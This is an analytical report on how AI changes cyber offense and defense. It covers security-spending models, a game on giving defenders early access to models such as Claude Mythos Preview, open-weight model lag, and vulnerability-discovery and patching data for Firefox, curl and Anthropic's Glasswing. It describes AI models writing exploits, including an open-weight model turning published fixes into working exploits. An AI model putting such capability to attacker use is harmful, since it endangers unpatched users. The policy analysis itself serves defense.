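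Spending little on defense may have been reasonable while skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 30 percent chance of earning $20,000, for an expected gain of $6,000. If the attack takes $10,000 worth of human labor, nobody launches it, and the firm is safe despite its weak defenses. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, and the firm has to reduce the attacker's chance of success to 5 percent to be safe again.

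A tenfold fall in costs would expose every firm whose expected value to attackers lies between $1,000 and $10,000, perhaps quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also expects more attacks because people without technical training will be able to launch them and investigators will find it harder to identify the attackers. It adds that companies tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Until then, a firm that judges the threat by its own history would see almost no risk. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, its estimate of the expected loss is out of date, so its budget would be too small even if calculated correctly from that estimate.

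More money may not fix a defender's weaknesses quickly. Years before attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, an audit recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its equipment, but Equifax did not make these changes in time. When a serious flaw became public that March, its staff overlooked an old web application that had it. Attackers got in through the application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans.

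The speed of the response can matter as much as its eventual size. An equilibrium gives the spending a firm would settle on after adjusting fully, but attackers can do most of the damage before then. This delay is a stronger reason for pessimism about small firms than any of the formulas, though *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes a largely qualitative argument and doesn't estimate how many firms would become profitable targets.

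### Does protection push attacks onto others?

Bono's claim that firms overspend on protection and this picture of firms that spend too little can both be right, because they concern different situations. Suppose two firms each stand to lose $10 million, and an attacker has time to attack only one. The attack succeeds 40 percent of the time, or 35 percent if the target has bought a $1 million upgrade. The attacker picks the weaker firm, or picks at random if both are equally protected.

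If neither firm upgrades, each has an expected loss of $2 million. A firm that upgrades alone avoids the attack entirely, while the other is certain to be attacked and has an expected loss of $4 million. Most of the benefit a firm pays for when it upgrades is the chance that the attacker will choose the other firm instead. Both firms therefore upgrade, and each has an expected cost of $2.75 million, which is more than if neither had upgraded.

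AI could end this competition by letting the attacker strike both firms. An upgrade would then no longer divert attacks to the other firm. It would prevent only $500,000 of expected losses and cost $1 million, so neither firm would buy it, and each would have an expected loss of $4 million. Overspending to divert attackers is therefore most plausible where skilled human attackers are still scarce, as in foreign intelligence operations against banks, and much less plausible for automated attacks on thousands of small firms.

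Firms spend too little on prevention when break-ins spread from one to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of connected institutions, each institution counts the harm that might come back to it but not the harm it passes on, so the best-connected ones fall furthest short of the spending that would be best for all. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring a minimum level of prevention cut expected harm by 39 percent, though that figure depends on parameters they chose for illustration.

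Defense can also divert an attacker from one method to another. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a method the defender can detect and one it can't. As detection improves, the attacker moves effort to the undetectable method. They conclude that detection increases the most serious kind of harm. In their example, harm from the undetectable method rises from 0.15 to 0.40, but total harm falls from 1.08 to 0.40. Better detection is therefore worthwhile unless the undetectable attacks do much more damage per unit than the others, as Nagaraj and Lee assume for irreversible ones. The attacker might also reduce its total effort once the easier method stops working, but the model excludes this by holding the total fixed.

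### When capability accumulates

Spending on cyber capability can also have lasting effects. Attackers keep the tools they build, and a defender who removes a dangerous function from a system doesn't have to remove it again. Nagaraj and Lee treat removing a dangerous function completely as a one-time expense, and detection as a continuing one because it must keep pace with the attacker.

Suppose the attacker's capability grows at a rate g per year and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r. If matching the attacker today costs K a year, the cost of matching it forever is

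K / (r − g)

With K at 0.5 and r at 10 percent, this is 5 if the attacker doesn't grow, 10 if the attacker grows by 5 percent a year, and 50 at 9 percent. It is infinite if the attacker grows by 10 percent or more. Removing the dangerous function costs 2 in the example, however fast the attacker improves. For instance, a bank could block an AI agent from making large transfers instead of monitoring every transfer it makes.

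The formula assumes that the price of detection never falls. On that assumption, detection would be hopeless, because AI capability is growing much faster than 10 percent a year. If the price falls at a rate f, the cost becomes K/(r + f − g), which is 5 again when f equals g. The argument therefore holds only if attackers gain more from AI than the people who build detection systems do, which is the question the models are meant to answer. The advantage of removal doesn't depend on who gains more, but it applies only to functions that an organization can do without.

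Nagaraj and Lee also model partial prevention, such as hardening a system without removing anything. Let a be the attacker's capability and P the defender's accumulated prevention. They change over time as follows:

rate of change of a = a × (0.5 × e^(−P) − 0.1)

rate of change of P = 0.3 − 0.5a

Prevention slows the attacker's growth, while a more capable attacker erodes prevention by finding new weaknesses. The two balance when the attacker's capability, a, is 0.6 and prevention, P, is about 1.6, but this balance is unstable. From a = 0.3 and P = 2, prevention keeps rising and the attacker's capability shrinks. From a = 1 and P = 1, prevention falls and the attacker's capability keeps growing. An early lead grows, as in a Hirshleifer contest, even with no difference in the two sides' tools.

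Prevention may also discourage attackers from building capability. In a separate calculation, Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker choose how much capability to acquire. Prevention that halves the harm from each unit of capability also halves the amount worth acquiring, so total harm falls to a quarter of what it was.

The unstable balance is weaker evidence about how spending responds, because the defender there adds prevention at the same rate whether it is winning or losing. Nagaraj and Lee say this isn't a game between two players who keep revising their plans. A government or a large bank that saw its protection eroding would probably spend more, which could bring it back from a losing position. A small clinic might not have the money or the warning to do so.

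## Does it matter who gets a new AI model first?

Attackers and defenders often use AI models from the same few companies, so a company can put defenders ahead for a while by giving them a new model first, however much each side spends. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *The Oracle's Gambit* as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker.

The laboratory moves first, and can release a new model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give it to the defender immediately and to the attacker some weeks later. The attacker uses the previous model until it gets the new one. The attacker and defender then race to exploit or patch the same flaws.

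### A race with unequal steps

The game lasts 48 rounds of one week each. In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw:

- The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which it can then use every week.
- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it, a ninth of them each week.

Shipping always works. The other steps succeed with a probability that depends on the side's AI model, and a side that fails can try again the next week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

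A week of exploitation does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and proportionally less as users install it. The defender's welfare is the negative of the total damage, minus 0.05 for each step the defender attempts. The laboratory wants this welfare to be high but loses 0.05 for every week it keeps the model from the attacker. Each side can see the other's progress, so Landolt and colleagues can find the best strategies by working backward from the last week.

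### Estimates from simulated experts

Nobody has measured how likely an AI model is to complete each of these steps in a week. Landolt and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts read standard test results and estimated these probabilities for five AI models. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared early through Project Glasswing, the average estimates were 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for writing an exploit, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing it.

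A step with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

| Model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

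Landolt and colleagues say the attacker finishes first because it has fewer steps to complete. But by their estimates, the defender finishes first on average with the two oldest models. The attacker overtakes it because the simulated experts estimated that exploit writing had improved 6.5-fold, while writing and testing patches had improved a little over threefold. If exploit writing had improved only as much as patch writing, the attacker would need about 10.5 weeks with Mythos Preview and would have no lead. The outcome therefore depends on an AI model's estimates of how quickly each skill has improved, as well as on the number of steps.

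The nine weeks for installing a patch have a firmer basis in a report by the security company Edgescan, which puts the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. But if that is the average, many organizations must take longer. In the game, no user takes more than nine weeks and the average is only five, so the game is too favorable to defenders on this point.

### Better models for both, or for one side first

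The table gives the main results for a game with two flaws. The welfare figure in the last row follows from the 3.48 gain that Landolt and colleagues report.

| Who has which model | Attack frequency | Defender welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker stays on Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |
| Defender gets Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker | 0.27 | −9.74 |

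When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency (roughly the share of weeks in which the attacker exploits a flaw) rises, but patches also arrive sooner, and the defender ends up about as well off as before. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Giving the defender the newer model while the attacker keeps the older one cuts the defender's losses by more than a quarter.

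The laboratory does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start. Keeping the attacker on the old model for all 48 weeks would add only about 0.3 to the defender's welfare and cost the laboratory another 1.2.

The 24-week length of the head start is one of the weakest results. It depends on the cost of delay, for which Landolt and colleagues had no public data, and it falls to 12 weeks if the game has one flaw instead of two. The result that some head start is better than none is more robust. They drew new probabilities 150 times for each of four successive releases, and a head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. But the draws reflect only how much the five simulated experts disagreed. All five ran on the same model and probably share its mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

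### What the game leaves out

The level of AI that both sides share makes little difference across the five models, but enough growth on both sides would help the defender in this game. Suppose AI became so good that every step succeeded at the first attempt. With one flaw, the attacker would have an exploit after two weeks and the defender would ship a patch in the fourth week. The total damage would be 6 units, 4 of them while users were still installing the patch. With two flaws, a defender who patched one and then the other could keep its total loss to about 10.5, compared with 13.2 when both sides have Mythos Preview.

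The game lasts only 48 weeks, so its results understate this benefit. With GPT-4o, the attacker needs an average of 39 weeks just to write an exploit, and damage after week 48 doesn't count. A longer game would include more of the harm from slow patching with older models.

The game assumes that installing a patch takes nine weeks, however good AI becomes. If AI helped users install patches within a week, the damage from one flaw in the example with perfect AI would fall from 6 units to 2. Because the delay is assumed, the game can't be used to predict whether AI will speed up installation.

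Saturation can't appear in the game either. The game has at most three flaws, because the calculations become too large with more, and all of them are present from the beginning. Each side also works on only one flaw at a time. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. At about ten weeks per flaw, the defender in the game would need more than 50 years to fix that many.

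Attackers can also be much faster than the game allows. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but had not yet sent them to users. In the game, an attacker can't use a fix until it ships, and then needs more than three weeks on average even with Mythos Preview. If both sides work faster than the game assumes while users install patches as slowly as before, slow installation accounts for an even larger share of the damage.

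### How long can a head start last?

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get the new model, or another one as good, during the head start. Open-weight models offer a way to check this, because their developers can't control who uses them. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI puts the average lag in overall capability at four months.

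In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on the short tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on the simulated attacks.

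If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, a 24-week head start (about five and a half months) would end just before they caught up. With a four-month lag, they would catch up almost seven weeks before the head start ended. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance.

In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security newsletter Risky Business argued in June 2026 that restricting Mythos no longer served much purpose. That was probably premature, because CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 to be "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

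Rival laboratories may be a more immediate problem. The game has only one laboratory, but one company's restraint achieves little if another sells attackers an equally good model. AISI saw a similarly large advance in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview. New models also appear faster than the game assumes, so an attacker would probably not have to use the same older model for 24 weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview followed two months later.

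Attackers may stay behind even after a public release if the developer can stop them from misusing the model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban some of them. If that works, attackers have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, and defenders get a head start without the developer delaying the release.

### Why capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the spread of AI capabilities to the falling cost of training. Better chips and methods let more developers afford a model of any given quality (the "access effect") and let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model than before (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others reach it later.

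A rough calculation shows how long "later" might be. If the cost of a given quality falls by a factor f each year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget trails by

ln(k) / ln(f) years

Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's budget would be six months behind, and one with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 21 months behind. This assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has access to the same methods.

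The real lag can be shorter, because a follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's work. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), or catch up immediately by stealing its parameters.

The performance effect gives defenders more reason for hope. By the time attackers can use today's best model, the leading laboratories should have a better one, and they could give each new model to defenders first. Pilz and colleagues describe the time before a dangerous capability spreads as a critical period for preparing defenses. But they expect the leaders' advantage to shrink where better performance stops being useful. For example, if an older model can already find nearly every flaw in a program,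 a newer one gives the defender little extra protection.

### Staged access in practice

The United States adopted a form of staged access in June 2026. An executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who then get access before everyone else.

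The partners' early access, not the 30 days, is therefore the closer equivalent of the 168 days in the game. Just Security points out that the order neither limits how long this access lasts nor defines a trusted partner. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days.

In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview has about a 4 percent chance of shipping a patch for a given flaw within four weeks and a 99 percent chance within 24 weeks, so a month's head start would not be enough. Real defenders can work much faster, as Mozilla did, but they still have to wait for users to install the patches.

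The framework also does nothing about the spread of open-weight models, because it covers only closed ones, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The government has not published the framework. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Since the leading open-weight models are largely Chinese, helping those rivals could also give defenders less time to prepare.

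Companies have also staged access to new models. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The company had argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that there is a limited "defender's window" before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

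Anthropic chose a different kind of delay later that month, postponing its latest model by six weeks to develop protections against misuse for hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In the game, withholding a model from everyone gives the defender no advantage, because the model doesn't change during the delay. But protections that hinder attackers more than defenders could give the defender an advantage that lasts after release.

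### Leaks and defenders left outside

A head start can harm defenders who don't get early access. If the model leaks, they face attackers who have a better model than they do, the opposite of what early access is meant to achieve. Pilz and colleagues list rival companies, states and major terrorist groups among those who might steal a model's parameters. Each additional partner with early access also creates another opportunity for misuse.

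A simple extension of the game shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of defenders with early access and let q be the chance that the model leaks to attackers at the start. Suppose that being one model behind costs a defender as much as being one model ahead gains it, and that when both sides have equally good models, it makes no difference which model they have. Compared with immediate release to everyone, early access then helps defenders on average only if

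s × (1 − q) > (1 − s) × q

This simplifies to s > q, where s is the share of defenders that early access protects and q is the chance of a leak. If early access protects 10 percent of defenders, a 10 percent chance of a leak cancels the benefit. Widening access protects more defenders, but it may also make a leak more likely.

The share should include everyone the program protects, even indirectly. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, all users who install the update benefit, so a program with a few large software makers could protect most people. It would do much less for a hospital with a badly configured network or a factory that runs its own custom software, because those organizations must fix the problems themselves. The executive order tells agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.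 But an organization that already takes months to install ordinary updates may not have the staff to use a head start.

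## What do the data on vulnerability discovery show?

A head start most helps defenders who can use it to find and fix a large share of the flaws in their software. In the search model, capability growth on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found about half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. The large AI searches of 2026 offer some evidence about whether defenders of real software have passed that point.

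Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that AI is shifting software security in defenders' favor. Until recently, skilled labor was so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of any program, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. The two sides seldom found the same flaws, so defenders didn't know about most of what attackers found. Fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, helped less than people hoped because it takes a lot of work to set up. An AI model can search almost any code with little preparation, which makes dense sampling possible for the first time.

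Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. Nobody had searched most of that code before, and severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in those programs as Mythos Preview did. But Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, because every patch shows attackers where a flaw was, and many users install patches late or never.

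Even if Chauvin is right, the search model is only modestly reassuring for defenders. Suppose a defender has fixed 75 percent of the flaws and an attacker finds 75 percent in an independent search. The attacker can then expect to hold 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19 percent, of all the flaws as zero-days, compared with 25 percent at the peak of the curve. The attacker's holdings fall to a fifth of that peak only when both sides reach about 95 percent.

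### Why yearly totals are a poor guide

The most quoted figure is the number of new entries in CVE, a public catalog that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier. Chauvin puts the total for 2025 at about 48,000. Forkast cites a projection of more than 60,000 for 2026, nearly ten times the number a decade earlier.

Yearly totals of discovered vulnerabilities rise when people search harder, whether or not software has become more dangerous. In 2026 Mozilla fixed a flaw that had been in Firefox for 20 years. It counts toward the 2026 total, even though the fix removed the danger for anyone who updates.

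CVE counts also depend on reporting rules. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that three CVE entries covered 316 flaws that Mozilla had found itself and fixed in Firefox 150. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), who work on Firefox's security, report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds. The same work could now produce about a hundred times as many entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure, since software makers don't have to request an entry for a flaw they discover internally.

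### Are the old flaws running out?

A better test is whether repeated searches of the same program find fewer and fewer vulnerabilities. Firefox has the best public record of such searches. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the results of the first two rounds, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) gives those of a later round.

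| Model | When | New flaws found in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 271 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | By November 2026 | 81 |

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary user behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still need to combine it with other flaws to take over the browser.

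The rounds differed in effort, so the fall from 271 to 81 isn't clear evidence of depletion. The first was a two-week effort in which Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then built its own system, which ran many searches in parallel and tested each suspected flaw automatically. It credits both this system and better models for the jump to 271. Mozilla's accounts don't show how much computing each round used, so they can't be used to calculate how many flaws were found for a given amount of effort.

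An early result can also be a poor guide to how many flaws remain. The first round found 22 in a heavily tested browser, and two months later the second round showed that many more remained.

Later Firefox fixes provide a rough check on Chauvin's estimate. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, found by all methods, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). If the 423 were 70 to 80 percent of the total, between about 105 and 180 remained. In October, Firefox 159 alone fixed 167 flaws that OpenAI's tools had helped to find, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That is close to the upper figure of 180, and it excludes any flaws fixed in the eight other numbered versions released since April.

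This counts against the estimate, at least for Firefox, but doesn't refute it. Chauvin estimated severe flaws, and some of the 167 may be minor or lie in code written after April. In May, Mozilla was pleased with the trend but did not think it had found everything.

Mozilla also has a more general reason to expect the supply of flaws to run out. It hasn't seen these models find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argues that people design software like Firefox in parts they can understand. If so, better models shouldn't keep uncovering entirely new kinds of flaws. Mozilla adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to follow.

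#### The case of curl

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is much smaller than a browser and runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in it before Mythos Preview scanned it in May, as daily.dev summarizes. The scan produced five reports. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes the outcome, which was a single confirmed flaw of low severity. At that moment curl looked close to exhausted.

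By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts. AISLE, a security company, has found 35 curl vulnerabilities over the past year or so. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning service found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely because many conditions would have to hold at once.

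In November the same service sent curl 45 more reports. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. These mostly trivial finds would fit a program with few serious flaws left, but they may not mean that curl is one, because a batch in May had seemed to show the same thing and curl has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg and the other maintainers see no sign that the reports will stop.

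The code of both programs keeps changing. curl's developers fixed a little over 200 bugs in about three weeks in autumn 2026, and any such change can add flaws while removing others. To account for this, Ozment and Schechter counted flaws in the oldest code separately in their 2006 study of OpenBSD. They found strong evidence that people were reporting fewer of those flaws over time. The decline was slow, with half of the old flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years, but it was a clearer sign of depletion than anything in the 2026 totals, which mix old code with new.

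### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

In the search model, overlap between the two sides' finds helps the defender, and a high rate would also suggest that few flaws remain. The best-known estimates predate current AI tools. In 2017 RAND, an American research organization, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. A Harvard group, also in 2017, estimated that searchers independently found 15 to 20 percent of flaws at least twice within a year. RAND studied flaws that the exploits' owners were keeping secret, while the Harvard group counted repeated reports of flaws that people were trying to get fixed.

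Both figures come from settings where searchers had found only a small share of the flaws. They also helped justify the custom of giving a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. If discoveries arrive at a steady rate, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within those 90 days is about 1.4 percent by RAND's figure and 4 to 5 percent by the Harvard figures.

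Landolt and colleagues argue that AI removes this protection, because many people can now find the same flaw independently at little cost. Such collisions do occur. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that someone had already patched 18 of the flaws Anthropic made public before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the security-data company where Garrity works, AISLE also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's own searches also turn up the same flaws more than once. The company lowered its count of reported flaws in November after finding that many were duplicates of its other finds, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

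Limited evidence also suggests that AI and human searchers overlap in the flaws they find. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in old versions of Firefox, the model found a high percentage of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have read about some of them in training.

These figures do not give a rate comparable to RAND's. The 18 flaws are a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew 245 other entries for reasons that include duplication. More importantly, companies announce the new flaws their models find. GPT-6 Cyber's 81 flaws were all previously undisclosed, so they do not show how many of Mythos Preview's 271 it would also have found. Mozilla had already fixed those 271, so GPT-6 Cyber could not have found them in the current version.

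Chauvin, too, expects a lot of overlap when both sides use the same AI model, but notes that attackers have long avoided overlap by concentrating on code that defenders' fuzzing doesn't reach.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the findings overlap. If both laboratories reached the same hard result at around the same time, others may soon follow. If the findings differ, there may be more such weaknesses to find. Chauvin had already named cryptographic protocols as the area where it is least clear how much remains for AI to discover.

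### How many finds get fixed?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how many flaws get fixed. They cover flaws it found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The figures exclude the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found, mostly in their own systems. The May figures in the table come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The later figures come from an update to the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

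| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over these five months, Anthropic's reports grew by about 650 a month and known patches by about 100. Garrity's figure of 421 patches for late August lies close to a straight line between the patch counts in the two columns, so the pace of patching hardly changed. The queueing models predict a growing backlog like this when flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

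Most of the possible flaws haven't reached that queue. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and judged 94 percent of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the whole process. It reports some flaws without the review, and these account for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later, not accounting for duplicates or unannounced fixes.

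Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only finished patches, which would exclude flaws that had not yet been patched.

#### How serious are the flaws?

A low share of patched flaws matters less if the flaws are trivial, and Claude tends to rate flaws as more serious than people do. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62 percent. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and maintainers 51.3 percent. The number of serious flaws is therefore probably well below the headline figures, though still in the thousands. Anthropic estimated in May that its finds up to then would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

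"Real" can also mean different things. Anthropic's 94 percent includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports in November described actual problems, but the maintainers judged that only 11 percent described vulnerabilities. The curl batch is an extreme case, since Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity.

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic keeps a public ledger that lets people confirm later what it had found and when. But when Garrity compared the ledger with the dashboard in late summer, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard 421. The totals are good enough to show that unfixed flaws far outnumber fixed ones, but not to make fine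 comparisons between months.

#### Who has the staff to fix them?

Organizations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in one release, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own programs patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, compared with 97 known patches from the open-source search as of about the same date. This fits Mosk's finding that the large firms in Project Glasswing did not become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported.

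Firefox's developers now spend 27 percent of their engineering effort fixing security flaws, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June.

Small projects have fewer people to reassign. Until early 2026, curl's main problem with AI was a stream of false reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that good reports began to arrive in large numbers in about March. These take more work because the maintainers can't dismiss them. Since October 26, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, partly so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws before a fix is out.

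### What would show saturation?

The figures support Chauvin's warning about a difficult transition more strongly than they support the estimate of 70 to 80 percent. AI has made dense searching possible, and fixing has kept pace for a well-staffed program like Firefox. But in the open-source projects that Anthropic searched, known patches cover fewer than 2 percent of the possible flaws on its list. An attacker who searched those projects today would find most of the same flaws unpatched. The search model depends on how many flaws the defender has fixed, and by that measure much of this software is still on the side of the curve where growth helps attackers.

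The transition could also outlast 2027. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting. It could take less time if many of those flaws are too minor to fix, or if AI begins to write patches that maintainers can accept with little checking. Anthropic also plans to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes. But clearing the backlog would take longer if new reports keep arriving at 650 a month.

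A direct test of saturation would be to run another model on an old version of a program, such as GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox 149, which came out before the April fixes. The testers would first have to check that the model had not learned about those fixes in training. Suppose it then found 300 flaws. If 240 of them were among the 271 that Mythos Preview found, then Mythos Preview had probably found about 80 percent of all the flaws, as Chauvin guessed. If only 100 were, it had probably found about a third. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, which would make this estimate too high, so the test would be more convincing with several different models and some human experts.

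The age of newly found flaws is an easier way to check whether old flaws are running out. curl's advisories list the versions each flaw affects, which shows roughly when it entered the code. Once the old flaws are nearly gone, most new finds should be in recent code. Of the dozen Firefox flaws that Mozilla described in May, one was 15 years old and another 20, so very old flaws were still turning up in the spring. If successively stronger models, each with the same budget, found almost nothing serious in code more than a year or two old, that would be good evidence of saturation.

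It would still be evidence about the code, not about the people who run it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and notes that users may not have installed it.

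## What do the data on cyberattacks show, and can they test the models?

A flaw that users haven't patched does harm only if someone exploits it. Several security companies record when attackers first use each flaw. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant reports the average "time-to-exploit", which is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw.

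| Period | Average time-to-exploit, in days |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

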